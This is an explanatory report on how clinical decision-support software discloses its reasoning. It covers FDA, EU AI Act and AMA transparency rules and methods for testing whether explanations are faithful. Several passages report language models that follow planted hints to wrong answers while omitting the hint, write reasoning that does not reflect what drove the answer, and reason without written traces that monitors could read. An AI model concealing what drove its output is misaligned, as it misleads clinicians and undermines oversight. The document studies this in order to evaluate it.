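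A tool can also pass without a guideline or studies that the doctor can look up. For example, one tool uses a patient's age and average daily steps to suggest follow-up for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. It compares the patient's steps over time with those of similar patients and points out limitations such as days with no data. If the patient left the step counter at home for a week, the doctor can recognise that the recorded drop in activity is not real.

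A software function that fails criterion 4 counts as a device, but it can still reach the market. Devices don't have to meet criterion 4, which is a test for the exclusion. FDA may want similar information when it reviews a device, but the mammography tool could in principle reach clinics without showing doctors its key variables. FDA's review would then partly replace the clinician's. That review can establish how well the tool performs across many patients, but doctors can't use it to determine whether the tool is wrong about a particular patient.

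### Why urgent tools cannot meet it

FDA rules out critical, time-sensitive tasks and decisions because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for a recommendation. Better disclosure can't fix this. For example, FDA would still rule out software that uses a radiologist's findings and other admission information to indicate whether a patient should go to a major stroke centre, even if the software displayed every input and rule.

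Before 2026 the agency treated urgency mainly as a reason for failing criterion 3, which concerns whether software supports or directs the professional. In the version of 6 January 2026, the agency moved most of this reasoning to criterion 4 but kept one reference to urgency under criterion 3, which National Law Review suspected was an oversight. The agency deleted that reference in the 29 January version. Criterion 4 is the better place for the rule because a short deadline limits how well anyone can review advice without turning that advice into an order.

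The guidance does not define "time-sensitive" in hours, so developers have to work from examples. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, can stay outside the device rules. The guidance classes software as time-sensitive if it assesses the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote. It does the same for software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate and blood pressure, although a doctor might have a day or more to respond to some of those predictions.

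One objection to the rule is that a doctor can learn a tool's purpose, method and validation before her shift, which leaves only the facts about the patient to read in the emergency. If there are three such facts, she can read them in seconds. Doctors use familiar bedside scores this way.

But the doctor may need to check the grounds as well as read them. Before disagreeing with a recommendation to transfer, she may have to examine the patient again or telephone the radiologist, and she may not have time. The rule keeps urgent tools under device regulation rather than banning them, so that some of the checking happens before the emergency. This is a reasonable regulatory line, but it doesn't justify hiding the grounds of an urgent suggestion, because a doctor with 30 seconds can still notice that the software has the wrong patient's weight.

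### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

In the US, showing clinicians the basis for a recommendation helps a developer avoid device regulation, whereas the European Union requires transparency as part of regulation. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body must assess it. This category will usually include decision-support software in class IIa or above.

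Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough that its "deployers" (the organisations or professionals that use it) can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Some items are conditional, such as a description of features that help explain the output, which is required only "where applicable".

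Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override that output in any particular situation. She must also be able to stop the system safely.

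Article 14 therefore describes what the person must be able to do, while FDA's fourth item describes what the output should contain. Neither EU article explicitly requires the system to warn that a laboratory result is missing. A hospital could argue that Article 14 implies this, because a doctor who doesn't know that the kidney result is missing can't interpret a dose correctly. That seems right, but the hospital would be relying on an interpretation. Article 14 does cover the power to override, which criterion 4 does not mention.

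Neither article applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they were already on the market, which could matter to public hospitals if they count as public authorities. A private clinic that buys a tool in 2027 might use it for years without either article applying.

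The rules could change again before 2028. The July regulation lets the European Commission limit some AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has also proposed a reform of the device rules that would amend the AI Act's list of product laws (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework for these products. The European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December.

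TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, is less worried about the legal structure. In *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, it expected that legislators would have transferred the Act's requirements into the device rules if the Act had stopped applying directly to devices. The important point for clinicians is whether the duties in Articles 13 and 14 would survive such a transfer.

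### Source attributes and graded evidence

In a 2024 rule known as HTI-1, the US federal health-IT office also set out "source attributes" that certified electronic health record software must let users see. Predictive tools supplied by the record developer have 31, including the tool's purpose, uses the developer cautions against, input features, external validation, measures of performance and the schedule for updates. Tools based on explicit evidence, such as a guideline, have 13, including the bibliographic citation.

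These attributes would have answered some of the doctor's questions about the mammography tool, especially those about inputs and validation. But they describe the tool in general, so she could read all 31 and still not know why it recommended an ultrasound for this patient.

In December 2025, the same office proposed removing the requirement in a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. A hospital should therefore check the current certification criteria before assuming that its vendor must provide the list. It can also ask for the same items in its contract, whatever the federal rule requires.

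The American Medical Association (AMA) has focused on the medical evidence behind a suggestion. Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that AMA delegates adopted a policy at their annual meeting in June that physicians should have enough information to make sound decisions with these tools. This may include the grading of the medical evidence and its data sources. The AMA will also work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on a framework for "evidence attribution", a way to trace a recommendation to the evidence that supports it.

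Grading shows how strong the evidence for a recommendation is, which a citation alone does not. Two tools may recommend the same drug, one because of a large randomised trial and the other because of expert opinion. A doctor whose patient has a reason to avoid the drug should find the second recommendation easier to reject. Attribution is especially important for large language models, which can cite references that don't exist or don't support the claim. The AMA council's report to the meeting listed such confabulations among the remaining problems.

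The policy doesn't bind developers, and the words "may include" give them wide discretion. The AMA is more specific about insurers. It wants regulations requiring health plans to disclose the clinical logic, evidence sources and version history of any AI tool they use to refuse coverage. A physician needs those details to contest a refusal. She could also use them to contest a treatment suggestion, so it is odd that the AMA asks for less in that case.

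### Facts about the tool and grounds for the patient

These requirements mix two kinds of information. Facts about the tool, such as its accuracy and intended users, are the same for every patient until the developer changes the tool, and they help a doctor judge whether to use it for patients like hers. The reasons behind each suggestion vary, and they help her judge whether the tool is right about a particular patient.

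| Requirement | Facts about the tool | Grounds for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion 4, items 1 to 3 | Purpose, users, inputs, method, data and validation | None |
| Criterion 4, item 4 | None | Relevant patient facts, with missing or unexpected values |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Purpose, accuracy, limitations and risks | Indirect, through any features that help explain an output |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Capacities and limits | Enough to interpret or override an output, but no list of contents |
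| HTI-1 source attributes | 31 items for predictive tools, 13 for evidence-based tools | None |
| AMA policy | Grading and sources of evidence, depending on the tool | Not specified |

Only the fourth item of criterion 4 explicitly covers missing patient data. A vendor could meet most of the other requirements with a good document, even if no doctor opened it during a shift. The document would still be useful, because a poorly validated tool can look convincing when it gives reasons for its advice about each patient.

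### A dose suggestion with a missing kidney result

Return to the man with an abdominal infection, and suppose the doctor keeps him on cefepime. The kidneys remove this drug, and too much of it can cause confusion or seizures. A tool suggests how often to give it, based on creatinine clearance, an estimate of how quickly the kidneys clear a waste product from the blood. For men, the widely used Cockcroft–Gault formula is:

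Clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × blood creatinine in mg/dL)

The man is 70 and weighs 72 kg, so his clearance is 70 divided by his creatinine. His last creatinine, from a clinic visit nine days ago, was 0.9, which gives a clearance of 78. The laboratory hasn't reported this morning's result.

For a patient who would normally receive 2 g every 8 hours, the drug's US labelling keeps that interval when clearance is above 60, but lengthens it to 12 hours when clearance is 30 to 60 and to 24 hours when it is 11 to 29.

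A poorly designed tool would use the old result and display "2 g every 8 hours". The calculation would be correct, and the screen would look the same as with a fresh result. But the infection may have damaged his kidneys. If his creatinine is now 2.0, his clearance is 35, and he would receive 6 g a day instead of the 4 g he should get.

A better first screen would show, in this order:

1. **The gap.** "No creatinine result for 9 days. Today's sample: sent, result pending." The wording should distinguish a pending result from a test that nobody ordered, because the doctor would respond differently.
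2. **What can go ahead.** "First dose: 2 g now." The labelling gives the same first dose when kidney function is reduced, except for patients on dialysis.
3. **How the result would change the interval.** "Every 8 hours if creatinine is below about 1.2, every 12 hours from 1.2 to 2.3, every 24 hours above 2.3." A very high result would need a further reduction.
4. **The data used.** Age 70, weight 72 kg (measured yesterday), last creatinine 0.9 with its date, estimated clearance then 78.
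5. **Relevant changes since that result.** For example, "Ibuprofen started 4 days ago", because this drug can reduce kidney function.

The gap comes first because it affects how the doctor reads everything below it. Without the second line, a warning about a missing result could delay an antibiotic the patient needs now. That line also gives the doctor several hours to choose the interval, although FDA might still regard dosing for a serious infection as time-critical.

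The tool should leave all three intervals unselected. Some doctors would prefer it to highlight "every 8 hours, assuming kidney function is unchanged", which is quicker and will often be right. But a hurried doctor could easily miss the assumption, and the highlighted choice would then work as a default.

The formula, the full dosing table, the date of the labelling, the intended users and the validation results can be one click away, because they seldom change what the doctor does for this patient in the next few minutes. When one of them does, it should move to the first screen. For example, the formula assumes that creatinine is stable, so if today's result is twice the previous one, the screen should warn that the estimate may be too high.

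### The objection that disclosure overloads the reader

Each line on that screen takes time to read, and a doctor may see dozens of suggestions in a shift. If every tool displayed its inputs, method, studies and limitations, she might skip all of it, including the line about the missing result. In an earlier study, most of the clinicians interviewed about AI tools insisted on a simple interface. On this view, requiring tools to display more and more makes doctors less likely to see what they need.

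FDA's guidance recommends putting the most decision-relevant information first and making further detail available as appropriate, to avoid information overload. In the 1970s, MYCIN similarly showed doctors a rule only after they typed WHY.

However, layering makes the choice of the first layer very important. A vendor has a commercial reason to put an impressive accuracy figure on the main screen and weak results for older patients behind a link. A contract that requires only "access to" the information would allow this. Hospitals should therefore specify what appears first, as in the dose example, and what must move to the first layer when a patient falls outside the tool's tested range.

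A hospital can also have a committee that includes a pharmacist and a statistician study the validation report once, before purchase, and decide which limits matter for local patients. This is more realistic than expecting each doctor to judge whether the validation data were independent, and hospitals already choose which drugs to stock in a similar way. But it departs from a strict reading of criterion 4, under which the professional should be able to assess these things herself. She would review the grounds for a recommendation about her patient directly, but rely on the committee for some facts about the tool.

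The objection is hardest to answer for a model that combines hundreds of variables. A complete list of the variables is unreadable, but a list of the top five may omit the combination that mattered, and good layout can't solve that problem.

For simpler tools, a hospital or developer can test whether the display works. FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to determine whether their software meets criterion 4. In the cefepime example, a tester could show doctors the screen for as long as they would normally view it, then hide it and ask which result was missing and what value would change the interval. If most can't answer, the screen has failed the test, even if it showed every item in the specification.

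## Checking that the reasons shown are the tool's real reasons

A tool's explanation can be plausible to a clinician without being faithful to how the tool actually produced its suggestion, so even a doctor who reads it carefully can be misled. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) illustrates the difference with a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will do well in exams but will miss the patient whose diagnosis depends on a subtle ECG finding.

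Suppose antibiotic software recommends a standard drug for the man with the abdominal infection and gives "no antibiotics in the past 90 days" as its main reason, when the recommendation actually depended on which ward he is in. The doctor confirms the stated reason in his history and follows the recommendation, but she has checked the wrong fact. If she instead knows that he took antibiotics last month, she will make the opposite mistake and think the recommendation is unsupported, even though the software would have made the same one with the correct history.

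Accuracy figures can't show whether a tool's stated reasons are its real ones. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current evaluations and argues that it needs its own score, because an answer can be correct and complete even if the stated reasoning did not produce it. How to test for faithfulness depends on the form in which the tool presents its reasons.

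### Rule traces

A rule trace lists the rules the software ran for a patient and the values that triggered them, as MYCIN's explanations did. If the software builds the trace from its own record of the run, the reasons shown are necessarily the ones it used.

If developers write the explanatory text separately from the code, they may later change a threshold and forget to update the text, so the screen will show a rule that no longer exists. A trace may also list only the rules that applied, so the doctor can't see that the software skipped a rule about resistant infections because a field was empty. Some rules also depend on a model that has no rules of its own. "Risk below 10%, so recommend a standard drug" accurately describes the last step, but the doctor doesn't know where the risk estimate came from.

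A hospital can test a trace by entering values on either side of a threshold. For the cefepime dose, a tester would enter a creatinine clearance of 61 and then 59. The interval should change from 8 to 12 hours, and the trace should cite a different row of the dosing table. If only the interval or only the cited row changes, the trace doesn't reflect the rules that ran. The tester should also blank each input in turn and check that the trace reports the missing value.

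### Heat maps and lists of influential variables

Models that read images or combine hundreds of variables usually have no readable rules to display. Developers instead estimate, after the model has run, how strongly each part of the input influenced the output. For an image, the result is a heat map, a coloured overlay on the scan. One common type, the saliency map, uses a gradient:

Saliency of a pixel = ∂(score for the diagnosis) ÷ ∂(value of the pixel)

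A saliency map shows how quickly the tool's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. According to *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques*, saliency maps do not distinguish pixels that support a diagnosis from pixels that contradict it. A bright patch over the lower right lung could therefore be evidence against pneumonia, though most doctors would read it as evidence for pneumonia. The map also does not show which feature of the patch mattered, which could be the density of the lung or the edge of a chest tube.

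Two methods can also produce different maps for the same model and image. In *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening, two methods generally highlighted similar regions of chest X-rays but occasionally differed in the extent and severity they indicated. A doctor who sees only one map cannot tell whether another method would have produced a different one.

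Developers sometimes check heat maps by asking clinicians whether the maps look sensible. For *PulmoX-Net*, a model that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories, clinicians reviewed 100 maps and gave them a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. They also found that 9% of the maps highlighted image artefacts. All 100 maps came from correctly classified images, so the review doesn't cover misclassified ones, where a clinician most needs a warning. A high score also shows only that a map highlighted the areas a clinician would have looked at, which may not be the areas the model relied on.

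A better test is to run the model again with the highlighted area covered, then with a random area of the same size covered. If the score falls equally in both cases, the map has not identified what mattered. The developer can also scramble the model's learned weights. If the map barely changes, it reflects the outlines in the image rather than anything the model learned.

LIME and SHAP are two common methods for explaining a tool's output when it uses data from the patient's record. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) explains that LIME approximates the model's behaviour close to one case, while SHAP estimates each variable's contribution with Shapley values, which come from game theory. A Shapley value is the variable's average effect over every order in which the variables could be added.

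Suppose a model estimates a 12% risk of resistant infection when it knows nothing about the man. If it knows only that he has had no recent antibiotics, the estimate is 8%. If it knows only that he has had no resistant culture, the estimate is 11%. With both facts it is 4%. The effects, in percentage points, are:

| Fact | Effect if added first | Effect if added second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
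| No recent antibiotics | −4 | −7 | −5.5 |
| No past resistant culture | −1 | −4 | −2.5 |

The two Shapley values correctly add up to the difference between 12% and 4%, but they don't show that the two findings together lower the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. If the doctor distrusts the antibiotic history, she might try to remove its effect by adding 5.5 points back to the 4%. That gives 9.5%, which is still below the 10% threshold for recommending a standard drug. But when the antibiotic history is left out, the model estimates 11%, and no prompt would have appeared.

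### Changing the reason said to be decisive

The most direct test of a stated reason is to change it and see whether the suggestion changes. Take a different antibiotic tool, which displays a 4% risk and names "no antibiotics in the past 90 days" as the main reason. A tester copies the record, changes one fact at a time and runs the tool again:

| Version of the record | Estimated risk | Suggestion |
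|---|---|---|
| Original: surgical ward, no recent antibiotics | 4% | Standard drug |
| Surgical ward, two recent courses of antibiotics | 5% | Standard drug |
| Haematology ward, no recent antibiotics | 13% | No prompt |

The explanation for this patient is not faithful, because the stated reason changed the estimate by one point, while the ward, which the screen didn't list, changed it by nine.

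One patient may be unusual, so the tester should repeat this with more records and, for comparison, also try reversing a relevant fact that the tool did not name. If reversing the named reason changes the suggestion in 6 of 20 cases, and reversing the unnamed fact changes it in 5, the named reasons hardly matter more than the others. With a language model, the tester should also rerun the unaltered records, because the answer can vary from one run to the next.

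If a clinician reverses a fact that the tool gave as a reason and the suggestion stays the same, the stated reason may still have been true. A patient may have several features that each point to a low risk, and the others can support the suggestion after one is reversed. Clinicians should therefore choose, before the test, changes that ought to alter the suggestion. Reversing a fact is also better than deleting it, because software may have its own way of handling a blank.

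### Citations retrieved by a language model

Many clinical tools built on large language models (LLMs) use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a library of documents and adds the passages it finds to the doctor's question. The model then writes an answer that cites those passages. These citations can fail in several ways, even though they look like the easiest kind of reason to check.

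The reference may be wrong. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which used orthopaedic guidelines, only 49.34% of the references were fully correct. That figure counts small typos as errors, so it may exaggerate the problem. But the study didn't check whether the cited papers supported the recommendations, and it warns that an accurate reference can still be irrelevant.

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked whether the sources that models cited supported their responses. Across seven models, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the cited sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

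*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models, most of them newer, on a fairly easy version of the task. The researchers wrote 222 questions that could be answered from four heart and diabetes guidelines, supplied the relevant sections, and told each model to attach an exact quotation to every claim. The four best models fully supported 72% to 78% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%.

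Most of the shortfall came from details that the quotation didn't cover. In one example, Claude Opus 5 advised a pregnant woman to take 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks. The quotation supported the drug and the dose but not the starting week. When Zhang and colleagues searched the sections the model had received, they found enough evidence to raise its supported share to 85.1%. So the model had usually not invented the detail, but a doctor would have had to search for evidence that the quotation should have included.

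Less often, a model changed "should" to "must", or applied advice for people with diabetes to everyone. These errors are harder to notice because the quotation is on the right subject.

The second test is therefore to read the source and ask whether it supports the claim for this patient. Suppose an LLM's answer about the man with the infection contains ten cited claims:

| Check | Claims that pass |
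|---|---|
| The source exists | 10 |
| The quotation appears in it | 9 |
| The passage supports the claim in general | 7 |
| The passage applies to this patient | 4 |

Three claims fail the last check because their sources excluded patients with poor kidney function, and this man's creatinine has doubled. The vendor could truthfully advertise that every citation is real, although only four of the ten help the doctor. Software can do the first two checks. It can also do much of the third, since the automated judge that Zhang and colleagues used agreed closely with two human reviewers. A person has to do the last check by comparing the source with the patient.

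A citation that passes all four checks may still be unfaithful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as correct if the source supports the statement, and as faithful only if the statement depended on the source. A model can produce an answer from its training and then attach a passage that happens to agree.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested a model that correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. When they pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead. They could move roughly one in seven citations this way on questions based on Wikipedia. The models were small and the questions were not medical, so the rate may not apply to clinical tools.

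*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that nobody can establish faithfulness from inputs and outputs alone, and examines the model's internal components instead. A hospital usually can't examine the internal components of a commercial model. But a correct citation may be enough for the doctor, because if the passage supports the drug for this man, she has a good reason to prescribe it, however the model arrived at the answer.

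Faithfulness matters more to the hospital that maintains the library. When a guideline changes, the hospital will replace the document and expect the advice to change too. But a model that answers from its training could keep giving the old advice while citing the closest passage in the new guideline.

### An LLM's written reasoning

LLMs can also write out their reasoning step by step, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model generates this text the same way as the rest of its answer. Each word can influence those that follow, so the reasoning may contribute to the answer. But the answer can also depend on factors that don't appear in the text.

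Afolabi and colleagues measured such omissions by giving 100 medical exam questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each with a hint that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases. A reader would therefore usually have seen a medical argument for a wrong answer, with no mention of the hint that prompted it.

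The nearest equivalent of an exam hint in a clinic is a doctor who types her own suspected diagnosis into the question. If the model follows her suggestion and justifies it on medical grounds, she may mistake its answer for an independent opinion. The effect may be smaller in practice, because a hint that claims to be the correct answer probably influences the model more than a doctor's "could this be viral?"

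In a second experiment, the same researchers asked each model to quote the part of the question behind each reasoning step. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. This changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

The model may still have used some of the other 90%. If two findings each point to appendicitis, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model used both. Afolabi and colleagues therefore describe their figure as a lower bound. They also report that removing steps tended to help more than it harmed, but the evidence for this is weaker because the models had answered only 8 to 14 questions wrongly at the start, and the difference was statistically clear only for GPT-5.

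Bolla and colleagues ran a similar test on six older or smaller models with 150 exam questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. One case described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Removing the heart defect changed GPT-4o-mini's answer, but removing the facial features did not. Two other concepts that counted as decisive, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are harder to interpret because they are the model's conclusions, not findings in the case as printed.

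Correct answers scored lower on this test than incorrect ones, at 21.2% against 39.8%. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. Much of the gap could also arise because easy questions contain several clues to the right answer, which makes the models' answers harder to disturb. Bolla and colleagues' comparison between models is more useful to a hospital that plans to use one LLM to check another. Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited, so two models can give the same answer and cite different reasons for it.

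In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinically important words in exam questions and checked whether the models' reasoning and answers changed too. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", one model still discussed the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of these edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer.

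Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the unchanged answers were mostly not errors. The unchanged reasoning is more worrying, because a doctor would expect a discussion of her patient to mention that the condition is chronic. But most of these models were small, and the rate varied from 26% to 96%, so a hospital should test its own tool instead of relying on the average.

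Results outside medicine are similar. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave two reasoning models hints. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined school mathematics, where each written step can be verified, and found that correct answers often came with invalid steps, especially on harder problems. Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models.

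A doctor can still use written reasoning if she treats it as an argument about the patient and not as a record of what the model did. She can check whether the stated facts are true of him and whether the conclusion follows from them. If both hold, she has her own reason to accept the suggestion. However, her knowledge limits what she can check, and the hint experiment shows that a model can also write an argument for a wrong answer.

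### Whether the clinician needs to see the reasons at all

If explanations are so often unreliable, perhaps hospitals should ask only whether a tool works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) compares opaque tools with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors accepted both drugs because they worked, while some treatments with a convincing theory behind them turned out to be harmful. London concludes that hospitals should not sacrifice accuracy for explanations, and should demand evidence that a tool performs well on a well-defined task.

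The comparison with drugs is persuasive about mechanisms, since a doctor doesn't need to understand the layers of a neural network any more than she needs to understand how lithium acts on the brain. But she knows which patients should not take lithium, and she can measure its level in the blood and watch for side effects. An opaque tool may come with no list of patients for whom it is unsafe and no early sign that it has failed. New drugs also go through clinical trials before approval, whereas software outside the US device rules needs no such evidence. A hospital that relies on London's argument should ask the vendor for evidence of the same quality.

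Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, give the argument a philosophical basis. They argue that a doctor is justified in believing an output if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow that process. Evidence of reliability includes validation, robustness tests, expert knowledge and the tool's history of success and failure. They add that an output's reliability doesn't by itself justify acting on it, so the doctor must still deliberate.

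The main argument for inspection is still that a tool can be wrong for the current patient even if it is right for 95 of 100. Suppose ten of the 100 have recently been in hospital abroad, and the tool is wrong for four of them but for only one of the other 90. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but it is about 99% accurate for most patients and only 60% accurate for those recently in hospital abroad, such as the man with the abdominal infection, who was treated abroad last winter.

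Defenders of reliability can reply that the developer should publish accuracy for each subgroup. That would solve the problem in this example. It won't help with rare combinations of features, because the validation study may include only two or three such patients. It also won't help when nobody recorded a fact, but to notice that gap the doctor needs only an accurate display of the inputs, with a line such as "hospital stays abroad: no information". Much of the case for inspection can therefore be met without explaining how the model combined the inputs.

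Other critics object to the quality of explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, argue that a heat map shows where a model was sensitive but not why, and that clinicians tend to fill the gap with a medically sensible reason. They think explanation methods can help developers audit a model but seldom justify an individual decision, and they recommend thorough validation instead. Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, point out that many explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Such explanations can give users a false sense of understanding and can differ between similar patients. They want regulators to focus on whether a tool is safe and effective when its intended users work with it.

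Measurements of heat maps and written reasoning mostly support these criticisms. The criticisms apply much less to a rule trace or a guideline passage, because neither approximates a hidden process. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), makes a similar exception for models that are interpretable from the start. It rejects after-the-fact explanations as a basis for users' trust, and recommends interpretable models along with systematic verification by experts.

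Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, accepts the criticism of such explanations but concludes instead that developers should build models people can read directly. She argues that if an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, it could replace it. Otherwise, the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. She disputes the common belief that using readable models reduces accuracy, at least where the data consist of meaningful variables. In her best-known example, from criminal justice, a rule list of a few lines based on age, sex and previous offences predicted re-arrest about as well as a proprietary score.

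*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model, trained on hospital records, that had learned that patients with pneumonia were less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a tool that used this pattern to decide who could go home would have been dangerous. Validation on similar records would not have exposed the fault, because the same pattern held there. Displaying the inputs would not have helped either, since a doctor who saw "asthma: yes" would assume that it had raised the predicted risk. A readable model shows the direction of the effect, so the doctor could see that asthma had lowered the prediction.

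This is a strong argument for trying a readable model first, especially for risk scores based on the patient's record. The INSPIRE antibiotic tool used a classification and regression tree, so its developers could in principle show the doctor the splits that led to her patient's estimate. The argument is weaker for scans and free-text questions, where a readable model may be much less accurate. A hospital that insisted on one for scans could miss more cancers. A busy doctor may also fail to notice a bad rule even when the model is readable.

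### Deciding with validation results alone

Suppose the hospital has an opaque tool with good validation results but no trustworthy explanations. The doctor can still decide whether to use it for this patient by comparing him with the people in the validation study. If he was recently in a hospital abroad and the study excluded such patients, she has a reason to set the suggestion aside, even without knowing how the tool produced it.

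She can also combine the suggestion with her own judgment, as she would with a laboratory test. Suppose the tool flags 90% of patients who have a resistant infection and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. Among 100 patients of whom 10 have a resistant infection, it will flag 9 correctly and 9 wrongly, so a flag is right half the time. If the doctor judges that this man belongs to a group where 50 in 100 have a resistant infection, the tool will flag 45 of them correctly and 5 of the others wrongly, so a flag for him is right nine times out of ten.

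This calculation assumes that the tool has not already used her information. If she suspects resistance because of an old culture result, and the tool used the same result, she is counting it twice. To avoid this, she needs to know which inputs the tool uses, even if nobody can explain how it combines them. The calculation also assumes that the tool's error rates hold for patients like this one.

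The clinician should rely less on the tool when a mistake would do more harm. She might accept an opaque suggestion to repeat a blood test, because an unnecessary test does little harm. She should want more support before withholding a broad antibiotic from a man who is getting worse, which she could seek by calling the hospital abroad or sending a new culture.

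## Measuring whether clinicians can tell good suggestions from bad ones

Even if a tool's stated reasons are true, they support oversight only if clinicians who see them catch more of its mistakes. Comparing clinicians' average accuracy with and without the tool is not enough to show this, because average accuracy can rise even if clinicians catch none of the tool's mistakes.

Suppose two wards use the same tool, each for 100 similar patients. On both wards, the doctor's first judgment and the tool's suggestion are both right for 70 patients and both wrong for 5. Only the tool is right for another 20, and only the doctor is right for the last 5. Without the tool, the doctors on each ward would be right for 75 patients.

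Doctors on ward A accept 15 of the 20 suggestions that would correct them, but also all 5 that would mislead them. Doctors on ward B accept only 10 of the 20 and reject all 5 misleading ones. Each ward decides correctly for 85 patients. The vendor then updates the tool, and it is now wrong for 10 of the patients whom the doctors and the tool both used to get right. If the doctors behave as before, ward A drops to 75, the number its doctors would get right without the tool, while ward B stays at 85.

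Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that when a tool is usually right, a change to it can raise accuracy by making people follow more of its advice, even if they get no better at judging that advice.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring the two behaviours separately. The clinician answers alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which she was first wrong and the tool was right:

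RAIR = cases in which she adopted the tool's right answer ÷ all cases in which she was first wrong and the tool right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which she was first right and the tool was wrong:

RSR = cases in which she kept her right answer ÷ all cases in which she was first right and the tool wrong

Ward A has a RAIR of 75% and an RSR of 0%. Ward B has a RAIR of 50% and an RSR of 100%.

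Both rates leave out cases in which the clinician and the tool agreed from the start. If a doctor thinks a patient has pneumonia, the tool suggests pneumonia, and she records pneumonia, nobody can tell whether she relied on the tool or on her own judgment. A study that didn't record her answer before she saw the advice would count this as correct use of the advice, although the advice may have made no difference.

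The two rates have to be read together. A doctor who never changes her mind has a perfect RSR and a RAIR of zero. One who accepts the advice in a random 40% of disagreements has a RAIR of 40% and an RSR of 60%. The rates add up to about 100% for any doctor who switches regardless of whether the advice is good, so only a sum clearly above 100% is evidence that a doctor can tell good advice from bad.

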